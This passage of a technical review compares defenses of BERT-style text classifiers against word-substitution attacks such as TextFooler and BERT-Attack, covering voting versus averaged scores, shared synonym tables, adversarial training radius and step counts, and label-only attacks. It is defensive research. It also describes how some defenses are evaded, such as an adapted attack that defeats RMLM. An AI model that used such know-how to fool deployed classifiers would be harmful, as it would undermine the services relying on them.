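Under TextFooler on AG News, RanMASK at 5% masking with averaged scores is only 2.4 points better than no defense, which is within the sampling error. With voting, it would beat FreeLB++, the winner of the benchmark, by 17 points, and SAFER would beat FreeLB++ by 27, so which defense ranks first depends on whether scores are averaged or votes are counted.

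The comparison may be less controlled than it looks. The voting accuracies of 78.6% for SAFER and 68.6% for RanMASK at 5% also appear in Zeng and colleagues' paper, with the same attack success rates. Two separate experiments with different attack limits are unlikely to agree that closely, so one paper probably reused the other's runs. SAFER had TextFooler's own synonyms in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, so part of its 46.8-point drop in TextDefender may come from losing the shared synonym table.

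If so, 78.6% should be compared with the 46.6% that SAFER reached with averaged scores and the attacker's table. Leaving aside the difference in attack limits, switching from voting to averaging would then account for 32.0 points of the drop and hiding the synonyms for 14.8. Zeng and colleagues used the same synonyms and attack for both versions of SAFER, and its accuracy fell from 78.6% with voting to 26.1% without it. On any of these comparisons, SAFER loses more than half of its gain when it stops voting.

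The "TextBugger" column in the voting comparison seems to mix results from more than one attack. The figures for undefended BERT and RanMASK at 90% with averaging match the BERT-Attack column of the main results, while SAFER's averaged figure matches the main results' TextBugger column. RanMASK at 5% with averaging has the same accuracy and success rate as SAFER. The TextFooler figures are more reliable, despite the doubt about two of the voting entries.

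### Why a unanimous vote stops the search

TextFooler relies on small changes in the classifier's scores to choose its next step. Consider an invented news item that an ensemble classifies from 100 random copies. The attacker has three replacements that work together, and "business" is the main rival to the correct label, "sports":

| Text sent to the classifier | Copies voting "sports" | Average confidence in "sports" |
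|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.92 |
| One word replaced | 100 | 0.78 |
| Two words replaced | 100 | 0.61 |
| Three words replaced | 8 | 0.44 |

An attacker who sees the averages learns that the first replacement helped, keeps it, and reaches the third. An attacker who sees only the vote gets 100 out of 100 both before and after the first replacement, so they restore the original word and try another. If no single replacement changes a vote, the search ends without testing the three together, even though the classifier is equally fragile in both cases.

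Voting also disrupts how the attack ranks words before replacing any, because all 100 votes may still be for "sports" after any one word is deleted. SAFER's 78.6% with voting is close to the 80.8% that undefended BERT kept when TextFooler chose words at random, so a defense could score this well mainly by disabling the ranking.

Zeng and colleagues used entropy, which is zero when all copies agree, to measure how one-sided the predictions were at the start of an attack. SAFER averaged 0.006, which could mean that about nine texts in ten had a unanimous vote and the rest had a 99 to 1 vote, which has an entropy of about 0.056. RanMASK averaged 0.025 at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%, the latter roughly the entropy of a 73 to 27 vote. The defenses with the most one-sided votes also lost the most when averaging replaced voting.

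Voting can mislead developers who tune a defense by its accuracy under attack. When Zeng and colleagues varied RanMASK's masking rate, accuracy with averaging was highest at 90%. With voting, accuracy was very high at 5%, fell steeply as the rate rose to 30%, and then climbed again towards 90%. A developer who relied on voting might choose 5%, even though RanMASK can certify robustness to almost no changes at that rate.

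Other research groups have found the same effect. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) tested a defense that adds random noise inside the network and hides the words with the largest loss gradients. On AG News under TextFooler, BERT with this defense kept 63.2% accuracy with averaged scores and 85.4% with voting, while undefended BERT kept 16.8%. The gain with averaging was therefore about two thirds of the gain with voting. Moon and colleagues used averaging for their main results because they thought voting would give a false impression of robustness.

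*MaskPure* (2024), which describes a defense that hides words and fills them in again, includes a more direct test. It compares averaged scores, the share of votes for each class, and a one-hot output, which is 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. The one-hot output did best under attack and averaging did worst. Vote shares and one-hot output give the same label for any set of votes, so apart from random variation between runs, the difference in their results must come from what the attacker can see.

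Averaging over a few random copies still leaves noise that can mislead the attacker. Moon and colleagues tested a model that hid four random words per copy. The attack succeeded on 65% of texts when the model used one copy and on 83% when it averaged 50. TextDefender's ensembles averaged only 16 copies on IMDB, so some of their scores there may still reflect noise.

### Should a defender know the synonyms?

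The argument for testing with separate synonym tables is that defenders cannot choose which synonyms an attacker uses. Moon and colleagues agree that it is often unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's table. Attackers also have a reason to look for a synonym source the defender doesn't know, since Yoo and colleagues found that the choice of source greatly affects the success rate.

The common synonym sources, including counter-fitted vectors, WordNet, HowNet and GloVe, are public, and the TextAttack library includes ready-made versions of the main attacks. A defender who expects attackers to use these tools can train on their synonyms, so a test that forbids this will understate the protection. TextDefender is also inconsistent, because it lets data augmentation use examples from a known attack but bars DNE, ASCC and SAFER from using the attacker's word list.

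Combining every public synonym table would not fully solve the problem. A larger table gives the defender more substitutions to cover, and methods that treat connected words alike can group "good" with "bad". It also couldn't list every substitution that BERT-Attack might generate for a particular sentence.

Accuracy with shared synonyms (46.6% for SAFER on AG News under TextFooler) is best treated as an estimate for attackers who use known tools, and accuracy with separate tables (31.8%) as an estimate for attackers who don't. Neither figure alone describes a service that faces both kinds of attacker. For a general ranking, the separate-table figure is better because it doesn't depend on the defender correctly guessing the attacker's synonyms.

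### Is voting a legitimate defense?

Both research groups that warn against using voting in experiments recommend it in practice. Zeng and colleagues expect it to greatly improve protection in deployed systems, and Moon and colleagues call it a practical defense against attacks that need the model's confidence. The operator of a real service does not have to give attackers informative scores.

Voting is also part of how SAFER and RanMASK work. Their certificates guarantee that a label will keep enough of the vote to win, and the proofs do not directly cover an average of raw scores. When TextDefender replaces the vote with an average, it tests a different classifier from the one the original papers certified. If a text has a valid certificate, the protection holds for any changes within the certified set, whether or not the attacker sees scores.

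Voting can make an ensemble more robust even when attackers have full access to it. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three image classifiers, each made with a different kind of adversarial training. Under attack, the ensemble kept 51.9% accuracy when it summed the classifiers' raw scores and 57.4% when it voted, even though the researchers designed new attacks specifically for voting. With summing, one easily fooled model with extreme scores could outweigh two correct ones.

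This benefit depends on having models that fail on different inputs. SAFER and RanMASK run all their copies through a single classifier, and with SAFER the classifier nearly always gives the copies the same label. The image result is therefore not a strong reason to expect real robustness from SAFER's vote.

The main objection to counting the benefit of voting is that any classifier can get it, since a service using FreeLB++ or undefended BERT could also return only the winning label. Comparing a voting version of SAFER with a version of FreeLB++ that reveals its scores therefore mixes the classifier's strength with the choice of whether to show scores. TextDefender's averaging rule avoids this by letting the attacker see informative scores from every defense. Giving the attacker only labels from every defense would be equally fair, and closer to how many services operate.

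### Attacks that need only the label

In 2021, Li and colleagues saw a lack of effective ways to attack voting ensembles, and *MaskPure* still called for better attacks in 2024. Label-only attacks are an obvious candidate because they never use the scores that voting hides. They generally start with a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels, then make it more like the original while checking that the label stays wrong.

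Early label-only attacks needed many queries, but recent work has reduced the number. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared five label-only attacks under small query limits. On AG News, these attacks succeeded on 78% of texts against undefended BERT within 100 queries and on 88% within 300. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, succeeded on 16% and 56% under the same limits. Hiding scores is therefore weak protection for an ordinary classifier, even when the attacker can send only a few hundred queries.

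Some of these successful attacks would not count under stricter rules. On AG News, the attacks changed an average of 13% to 39% of words, depending on the attack and the query limit, while TextDefender allows at most 30% in any text. In a test by Guo and colleagues, ten volunteers gave the original label to 63% to 70% of the altered short film reviews and 64% to 91% of the altered IMDB reviews. Some attacks had therefore probably changed the sentiment of the text, which would make the classifier's new label correct.

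Guo and colleagues did not attack SAFER, RanMASK or any other voting defense, so their results don't show how far the accuracy of these defenses would fall. Random replacement and masking might still disrupt a label-only attack, since an altered text that fools the model in one random vote may fail in the next. But a unanimous vote no longer gives the defender the advantage it had against TextFooler. Until someone tests label-only attacks on voting ensembles, the 78.6% for SAFER and 68.6% for RanMASK at 5% show only how well these defenses resist attackers who depend on scores.

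## What FreeLB++ showed about perturbation radius

FreeLB++ needs no synonym table and predicts from a single copy of the text, so TextDefender's rules on shared synonyms and voting do not put it at a disadvantage. On AG News under TextFooler, it keeps 51.5% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB. The difference must come from training, and Li and colleagues attribute it to FreeLB++'s larger perturbation radius, which lets it train on word vectors shifted further from the original text.

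### Removing the projection and adding steps

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's projection, which pulls any shift longer than ε back to the surface of the ball, and takes more ascent steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Li and colleagues call these numbers the "step size", but their experiments make clear that they mean the number of steps, t. They made the same change to PGD-K and call the result PGD-K++.

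Without the projection, only the steps limit the shift. Each step adds a vector of length α, and a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths:

‖δ_{s+1}‖ ≤ ‖δ_s‖ + α

Applying this t times gives

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + tα

Li and colleagues omit the small random initial perturbation δ_0 and write the limit as tα. With α fixed, t now determines how large the perturbation can get during training.

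The shift reaches this limit only if every step points the same way. Thirty steps of 0.1 in one direction give a shift of 3.0, but if each step were at right angles to the shift so far, the total would be √30 × 0.1, or about 0.55. The true length is probably closer to 3.0, because Yang and colleagues found that one step and several steps produce shifts in nearly the same direction.

Neither change does much alone. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, estimate the number of different distances at which it trains as the smaller of t and

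⌈(ε − ‖δ_0‖)/α⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For their film-review task SST-2, with ε = 0.6, α = 0.1 and a typical start of 0.35, this comes to four. Running 30 steps at that radius would leave most of the points on the surface of the ball, no further out than the fourth.

Dropping the projection without adding steps would also have almost no effect. In five of FreeLB's nine published settings (SST-2, QQP, RTE, MRPC and CoLA), a perturbation with a typical random start would still be inside the ball at the last training point, even if every step pointed straight outwards. In the other four, it would leave the ball only if the gradient happened to line up with the random start, which is very unlikely when the perturbation has tens of thousands of entries. Ivgi and Berant's version of FreeLB had no radius limit but took only two to four steps, so its perturbations could not move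 nearly as far as they could in 30 steps of the same size.

Only one of FreeLB's nine published settings uses the ε of 0.01 that Li and colleagues call usual. The other eight radii lie between 0.1 and 1, the two larger values that Li and colleagues tested. Zhu and colleagues also used 0.01 in the FreeLB paper to check their robustness measurements, but they limited the perturbation to 0.01 times the norm of the text's embedding matrix, so there 0.01 is a relative limit rather than an absolute radius. FreeLB++ mainly adds more steps to FreeLB as published.

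### The radius experiment

Li and colleagues trained PGD-K and FreeLB on AG News with three radii. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | – | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| PGD-K | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD-K | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD-K | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
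| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Under TextFooler, PGD-K's accuracy doubles between the smallest and the middle radius. FreeLB improves more gradually, by 5.6 points over that step and 9.7 over the next. At ε = 1 the two are 0.6 points apart, well within the sampling error of about 4 points for 1,000 texts. PGD-K trains on one shifted point and FreeLB averages over several, so their similar accuracy suggests that the size of the shift matters more than the algorithm.

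The result also changes how to read the benchmark's ranking. PGD-K came last of the eleven defenses under TextFooler on AG News, with 24.8%. Changing only the radius, to ε = 0.1, raises its score to 43.6%, which would put it second, behind FreeLB++ and five points ahead of data augmentation. Under BERT-Attack, its 45.1% at the same radius would also put it second, behind RanMASK. FreeLB's benchmark score of 31.6% is closest to its score at the smallest radius, which suggests that Li and colleagues used a smaller radius in the main comparison than most of those in the FreeLB paper.

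Li and colleagues also trained both methods with no limit on the radius, and every figure matches the row for ε = 1. They explain that the steps never carry the shift as far as 1, so a limit of 1 has no effect. If so, the largest shifts in this experiment were shorter than 1, but we can't tell by how much because the paper does not give α or t for these runs. The bottom row for each method is best read as the result of letting the shift go as far as the steps took it.

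One of the PGD-K figures at ε = 1 must be wrong, because an accuracy of 45.2% under TextFooler and an attack success rate of 55.3% would mean that the model classified 101% of the texts correctly before the attack. If the success rate is correct, accuracy under attack was about 42.5%, slightly lower than at ε = 0.1. Whichever figure is wrong, PGD-K did not measurably improve beyond ε = 0.1, and its score at ε = 1 is within sampling error of FreeLB's.

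Radius cannot explain FreeLB's score at ε = 0.01. A shift that small, spread over a whole news item, should barely change training, and PGD-K at that radius is within the sampling error of undefended BERT under TextFooler. Yet FreeLB keeps 30.5% accuracy under the same attack. That is 11.4 points above undefended BERT, or 43% of FreeLB's gain at ε = 1. Under BERT-Attack, it gains 16.4 points. Averaging the gradient over several passes may itself help, particularly if dropout switches off different parts of the network on each pass. The difference may also be chance variation between the two training runs, since Li and colleagues report no repeats.

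### BERT-Attack and clean accuracy

Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB does not improve as the radius grows. Its three scores, 43.6%, 40.0% and 42.5%, are within sampling error of one another. PGD-K improves by almost 14 points, but it starts much lower and ends only 1.7 points above FreeLB's score at the smallest radius. The larger radius therefore raised PGD-K to about the level FreeLB had already reached without it.

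This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues reported 48.2% in their preprint and later revised it to 42.5%. With the preprint figure, FreeLB would gain 4.6 points between the smallest and largest radius, just outside the sampling error. Whether a larger radius helps FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News therefore depends on which figure one accepts, and neither is explained.

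Li and colleagues also write that clean accuracy rises with ε, but their results do not support this. Both methods have their highest clean accuracy at ε = 0.1, and FreeLB falls from 95.5% to 94.9% at ε = 1. AG News has about 7,600 test items, so a drop of 0.6 points is within sampling error. It is safer to conclude that the larger shifts reduced clean accuracy little, if at all, on this dataset.

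### PGD and FreeLB on other datasets

Two later papers ran PGD and a version of FreeLB side by side as baselines for new methods. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, whose team overlapped with TextDefender's, used 10 ascent steps for every method and averaged three training runs. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, were looking for a cheaper form of adversarial training. The accuracies under TextFooler, in percent, can be compared within a row but not between rows from different papers, because the attacks had different limits:

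| Paper | Dataset | PGD | FreeLB or FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ε = 1 | AG News | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Xi and colleagues | AG News | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | IMDB | 40.7 | 48.2 |
| Xi and colleagues | IMDB | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | SST-2 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| Xi and colleagues | SST-2 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

On AG News, the two methods are level in all three papers. On IMDB and SST-2, the FreeLB version leads in both later papers, although the IMDB lead in the second is within sampling error for its 500 texts. The clearest gap is on SST-2, where Xi and colleagues found that PGD barely improved on ordinary BERT's 17.9%, while FreeLB added 11.5 points. Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB++ led by 12.6 points under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

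The two algorithms are nearly equal at a large radius on AG News, but there is no good reason to assume the same holds for film reviews. Radius may still explain part of the difference on other datasets, since Xu and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps but do not state the radius they used for PGD. Varying ε for both methods on IMDB would help separate the two explanations.

### The number of steps

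Li and colleagues next varied t with the projection removed. Accuracy rose with t, reached a peak and then fell, but the peaks came at different points:

| | Peak in clean accuracy | Peak in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-K++ | t = 5 | t = 10 |
| FreeLB++ | t = 5 | t = 30 |

A developer choosing t for robustness therefore sets it higher than the value that gives the best clean accuracy. This reduced clean accuracy only slightly on AG News, where FreeLB++ with 30 steps still classified 95.1% of unaltered items correctly, more than ordinary BERT.

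FreeLB++ did best with 30 steps and PGD-K++ with 10, but the two methods use their steps differently. PGD-K++ trains only on the point it reaches after its last step, which at t = 10 is ten steps from its starting point. FreeLB++ averages over the random start and the points after each of the first 29 steps, so at t = 30 its average training point is 14.5 steps from the start. If both methods used the same α and the steps ran roughly straight, the shifts that worked best for FreeLB++ were on average about one and a half times as long as those for PGD-K++, rather than three times.

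In a September 2025 preprint, *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They approximate the loss at a shifted point as the loss on the original text plus one term for each step taken. PGD trains on the last of k points, so all k terms count in full. FreeLB averages the loss over the points, so the first step's term appears in all of the averaged losses and the last step's in only one. FreeLB's terms therefore have a total weight of (k + 1)/2. With 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, the totals are 10 and 15.5. (FreeLB's published algorithm never trains on the point its last step produces, which makes its total 14.5.) The approximation assumes tiny steps, so it may hold poorly for long shifts.

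The same analysis may explain why FreeLB can train with larger steps than PGD. FreeLB always includes points close to the original text, so part of its training signal comes from nearly clean examples. On SST-2, Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that PGD reached higher robustness but lost much more clean accuracy, and that FreeLB could still train at step sizes where PGD could not. Xu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues instead found FreeLB more robust on SST-2, so the order of the two methods there seems to depend on their settings.

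Xu and colleagues repeated the step experiment for FreeLB++ on SST-2, with attacks that could change at most 20% of the words. In percent:

| Steps | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.5 | 24.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 27.5 | 24.9 | 28.9 |
| 10 | 92.2 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 33.9 |
| 15 | 91.1 | 36.2 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

Clean accuracy again peaks at five steps, then drops by two points. Accuracy under all three attacks is still rising at 15 steps. Xu and colleagues write that too many steps slightly lower the robustness of their own method, MAWP, which also shifts the model's weights during training. MAWP's accuracy under TextFooler peaked at 42.6% with 10 steps and fell to 38.4% with 15. The best number of steps therefore depends on the rest of the training method as well as the dataset.

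These results give some evidence of a benefit under BERT-Attack, which FreeLB did not show in the radius experiment. Going from 3 to 15 steps added 6.3 points under BERT-Attack, about half the gain under TextFooler. On AG News, where Xu and colleagues used 10 steps, FreeLB++ beat ordinary BERT by 10.4 points under BERT-Attack and by 23.7 under TextFooler. None of these papers explains why the benefit is smaller under BERT-Attack.

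### Reach, computation and training length

Raising the number of steps, t, from 3 to 15 lets the perturbation move farther, but it also takes five times as many passes through the network for each update. FreeLB++ then averages over 15 points instead of 3, so the random starting point contributes a fifteenth of the update instead of a third. Any of these changes could affect robustness, and the step experiments cannot separate their effects.

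Varying the step size α changes how far a perturbation can reach without adding passes or points. Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied it for PGD and FreeLB with BERT on SST-2. As the step size grew, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell, until the shifts became so large that training failed to converge. The size of the shift therefore matters separately from the number of steps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that existing methods could hardly improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy, a less favourable conclusion than Li and colleagues reached.

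Text length may explain part of this disagreement. SST-2 consists of single sentences, so a shift of a given total size moves each word further than it would in a 44-word news item. Xu and colleagues also saw clean accuracy fall on SST-2 as they added steps, while their FreeLB++ model for AG News stayed above ordinary BERT (95.3% vs. 94.5%).

Step sizes from different papers are hard to compare directly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.07 and had trouble at the upper end, but with the published FreeLB setting for SST-2, training works without difficulty at 0.1. Zhu, Liu and colleagues must have either taken many more steps or measured step length differently, so a radius or step size copied from one paper into another code base may produce quite different training.

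Yang and colleagues tested how the size of the shift affects their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT). FAT takes one step of length ε from a starting point based on the shift it found for the same text in the previous round of training. They tried lengths from 0.1 to 1.0 on IMDB, AG News and QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Robustness was highest at 0.2 and fell significantly for longer steps. Clean accuracy hardly changed up to 0.4 and then declined, most on QNLI.

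This peak at 0.2 fits the results for PGD-K, which gained nothing measurable beyond ε = 0.1. It is harder to reconcile with a version of FreeLB++ that does best after 30 steps, unless those steps were very short. The gradient at the original text gives the direction in which the loss rises nearby, so a single step of length 1.0 may overshoot the region where that direction is still useful. A search with many steps can adjust its direction as it goes.

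Training length may matter as much as radius. Yang and colleagues trained FAT for 30 epochs with two passes per update and PGD for 10 epochs with six, so both used the same amount of computation. On AG News under TextFooler, FAT kept 62.3% accuracy and PGD kept 37.2%. A version of FAT that started from random noise kept 60.8%, so little of the lead came from reusing earlier perturbations. FAT stayed well ahead of the other defenses even at the worst step length they tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on finding the right radius. Its robustness rose quickly over the early epochs and levelled off at about 30.

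Yang and colleagues took the PGD figures from an earlier paper instead of running PGD themselves, so some of the 25-point lead may come from differences in code or test texts. More rounds do not help every method. On SST-2, Xu and colleagues saw the robustness of FreeLB++ drop clearly towards the end of a 40-round run.

### Do the shifts reach the synonyms?

Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the effect of t, in which adversarial training explores the space of word vectors. With few steps, training explores only a small region around each text, and a strong attack moves the text outside that region. With too many steps, the shifted examples no longer resemble the original text, and learning from them damages the model. If training protects the model by covering the attacker's substitutions, the explored region has to be large enough to contain them.

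Whether the radius is large enough depends on how a shift is divided among the words. The length of a shift is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, so a shift of length 1 spread evenly over 44 words moves each word by 1/√44, or about 0.15. In a 208-word review, it moves each word by 0.07. An attacker changes only some of the words, so each changed word can move farther within the same radius. If an attacker replaces 13 words, the most that TextDefender allows in an average news item, and each replacement is at distance d from the original word, the whole text moves by d√13. A ball of radius 1 contains the altered text only if d is at most 0.28.

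At ε = 0.1 the permitted distance falls to 0.028. BERT's word vectors have 768 entries, so a word and its synonym would have to differ by only about 0.001 per entry on average. That seems far too close for two different words, yet PGD-K had already made nearly all of its gain at this radius. Li and colleagues do not report how far apart synonyms lie in BERT's vectors, though anyone with the model could measure it. Unless those distances are tiny, the protection at ε = 0.1 cannot come from training on perturbations that reach all the way from a word to its synonym.

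Results for texts of different lengths raise a second difficulty. If the shift had to reach each word's synonyms, longer texts would need a larger total shift, because more words share it. Yet FreeLB++ uses fewer steps on IMDB, which has longer texts, than on AG News. If α were the same and all steps went in the same direction, the average shift per word would be about 6.5 times smaller on IMDB. But the gain over FreeLB under TextFooler is only slightly smaller, at 15.9 points on IMDB and 19.9 on AG News. Yang and colleagues also found that a shift of length 0.2 worked best both for reviews averaging 268 words and for news items averaging 40. Gradients don't spread a shift evenly, so a few important words may move much further than the average, and Li and colleagues may have used different values of α for the two datasets. Still, neither result is what we would expect if robustness depended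 on reaching the synonyms.

"Explore" also overstates what the training does. The shift for a news item has more than 30,000 entries, and each update visits at most 30 points along one path. Even a path that reaches as far as a synonym will usually go in a different direction from it.

Xu and colleagues suggest a different mechanism: training on larger shifts flattens the loss around each text. They moved SST-2 texts along two random directions in word-vector space and plotted the loss. The surface became flatter as FreeLB++ steps rose from 5 to 10 to 15. If the loss changes slowly near a text, it may also change slowly a little beyond the region covered in training, so training could give some protection against synonyms outside that region. Xu and colleagues add that if the surface becomes too flat, the model separates the classes poorly, which would explain the decline at high t. However,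 plots along random directions are limited evidence because an attacker chooses the most harmful direction available.

Their measurements inside the network are more informative. They took texts that TextFooler had altered almost enough to change ordinary BERT's prediction, and measured how much each layer's output differed between the original and altered versions. At the word vectors, the difference was about the same for all the trained models except InfoBERT, which compresses its word vectors. In the later layers, the more robust models showed smaller differences. Adversarial training therefore seems to leave the distance between a word and its replacement largely unchanged, but to reduce how much that distance affects later layers.

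## Later comparisons on other datasets and models

Li and colleagues ranked eleven defenses only on BERT, using news items of about 40 words and film reviews of about 200. Four later papers ran some of the same defenses on shorter texts, other tasks and newer models. All four also introduce their own defenses, which come first in most of their comparisons. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so the figures for older defenses are safest to read as gains over the undefended model in the same experiment.

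### FreeLB++ run by other groups

Two of the papers include FreeLB++ itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RMLM*, trained it on AG News, IMDB and SST-2 and attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, with no limit on queries or on the share of words changed. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, gave it 30 ascent steps and kept close to TextDefender's limits, with 500 texts per dataset. They also tested it on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews. These are the accuracies under TextFooler, in percent, beside the earlier results:

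| Paper | Dataset | No defense | FreeLB++ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | 19.1 | 51.5 | 32.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News | 23.9 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | AG News | 39.0 | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| Formento and colleagues | AG News | 30.4 | 52.8 | 22.4 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 10.3 | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | IMDB | 1.8 | 32.0 | 30.2 |
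| Wang and colleagues (RMLM) | SST-2 | 21.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 |
| Formento and colleagues | MR, with BERT | 13.8 | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| Formento and colleagues | MR, with RoBERTa | 12.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |

FreeLB++ raised accuracy under attack by 22 to 32 points on AG News in all four groups' tests, and by 30 and 35 points in the two IMDB comparisons. Its benefit on these datasets is one of the better-replicated results in this literature. The benefit is much smaller on single sentences. For BERT on MR, it is within the sampling margin of about 4 points, and under TextBugger the model trained with FreeLB++ kept 3.8% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for the undefended model.

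Short reviews may be harder to defend because their sentiment can depend on two or three words. In an example from Formento and colleagues, the attacker replaced "juicy" with "fecund" in a sentence praising an actress for "a big, juicy role", and ordinary BERT changed its label to negative. A long review or news item usually repeats its evidence, so a defended model can use what remains when a few words change.

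FreeLB++ does not keep its first place in either paper. In the RMLM experiments it had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets, but RMLM beat it under TextFooler on each of them, and RanMASK beat it on IMDB by 51.6% to 32.0%. The largest difference from TextDefender's results is on IMDB under BERT-Attack, where FreeLB++ kept 8.7% accuracy, compared with 39.9% in TextDefender. The missing attack limits probably explain much of this difference. BERT-Attack changed an average of 32% of the words in its attacks on FreeLB++, while TextDefender allows at most 10%. Against RanMASK it changed 60%, which goes well beyond ordinary synonym substitution.

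Wang and colleagues also tested SEM, a defense that replaces each word with a code shared by its cluster of synonyms and that TextDefender does not include. On AG News, SEM's accuracy was 65.7% under TextFooler, level with FreeLB++. Under BERT-Attack it was 24.6%, well below the 38.8% of undefended BERT. A defense that relies on one synonym table can therefore be worse than no defense when the attacker gets replacements from another source.

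RMLM's accuracy under attack depends partly on confusing the attacker. Its random replacements add noise to the scores the attacker sees, and it filters out inputs whose two restorations get different labels. Removing the filter lowered accuracy under attack by about 10 points on average across the nine results for BERT. Wang and colleagues also adapted the PWWS attack to RMLM by letting it insert special tokens that the restoring model would try to replace. Accuracy on AG News fell from 76.3% to 46.4%, close to the 45.1% that undefended BERT keeps under ordinary PWWS.

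Formento and colleagues compare FreeLB++ with A2T, a form of discrete adversarial training that regenerates its attacks, which TextDefender does not do. On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB++ kept 52.8% accuracy and A2T kept 41.6%, a gap well outside sampling error. On MR with BERT, neither clearly beat the undefended model. One-time augmentation with TextFooler examples reached 51.6% on AG News, about as good as FreeLB++, but that model was trained on the same attack used to test it.

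SemRoDe, their own method, attacks a tenth of the training texts once and adds a term to the loss:

L = L_base + λ · L_dist

L_base is the ordinary loss, L_dist measures the distance between the final vectors of the original and attacked texts, and λ sets the weight of L_dist. On MR with BERT, SemRoDe kept 39.0% under TextFooler, and it kept 38.2% even when its training examples came from PWWS, which uses another synonym source. The second result did not hold on AG News, where the PWWS-trained version kept 35.0%, far below FreeLB++. Formento and colleagues froze the first 11 of the model's 12 layers only for SemRoDe, so their comparison mixes the effect of the new loss term with that of freezing layers.

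### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin aimed to widen TextDefender's scope. Their datasets cover sentiment (SST-2 and MR), paraphrase (MRPC), inference between sentences (SciTail) and commonsense multiple-choice questions (SIQA and CSQA). They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later model of similar design) and BGE-M3, an embedding model with about five times as many parameters as BERT. They attacked the entire test set of each classification dataset, using TextAttack's default settings for TextFooler and TextBugger instead of TextDefender's limits.

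They included only defenses that work on any task and without a synonym table, which leaves out DNE, ASCC and SAFER. Three of their seven existing defenses, PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT, shift word vectors. The other four change how the model learns from ordinary texts.

Flooding-X stops the training loss L from settling below a chosen level b. Its objective is

|L − b| + b

With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 still counts as 0.3, but a loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16, so the next update pushes it back up. The aim is to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

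Label smoothing serves the same purpose by changing the training target. The trainer spreads a small share of the probability over all classes, so the target for the correct class is below 100%. With a share of 0.2 and two classes, the target is 90% for the correct class and 10% for the other. For each text, adversarial label smoothing distributes that share in whichever way raises the loss most.

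Raina and colleagues proposed temperature-based training in 2024. It divides the raw class scores by a fixed number during training, and Wang and Lin used 10. They abbreviate the method as TTSO and add a variant, TTSO++.

These are the accuracies in percent. All columns are for BERT except the last, and all but the first are under TextFooler:

| Defense | SST-2, clean | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | SST-2, BGE-M3 |
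|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 44.5 | 6.6 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 50.2 | 6.6 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 47.0 | 6.4 |
| TA-VAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 52.2 | 6.7 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 49.6 | 4.5 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 48.0 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 50.8 | 13.0 |
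| TTSO | 91.7 | 41.6 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 47.6 |

Temperature-based training leads by more than 20 points on SST-2, MR and MRPC with almost no loss of clean accuracy, though part of that lead may come from how the training changes the scores an attacker sees. On SciTail the lead nearly disappears, and TA-VAT matches TTSO. Both kinds of label smoothing beat all three embedding-space methods on SST-2 but none of them on MRPC.

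Embedding-space training protects the newer models even less than it protects BERT. PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT each leave BGE-M3's accuracy within one point of the undefended model's on SST-2, MR and MRPC. FreeLB lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 7.8% to 6.4%, and PGD lowers DeBERTa's accuracy on MR from 9.9% to 5.4%.

TTSO++ raises the temperature a little when the model is unsure:

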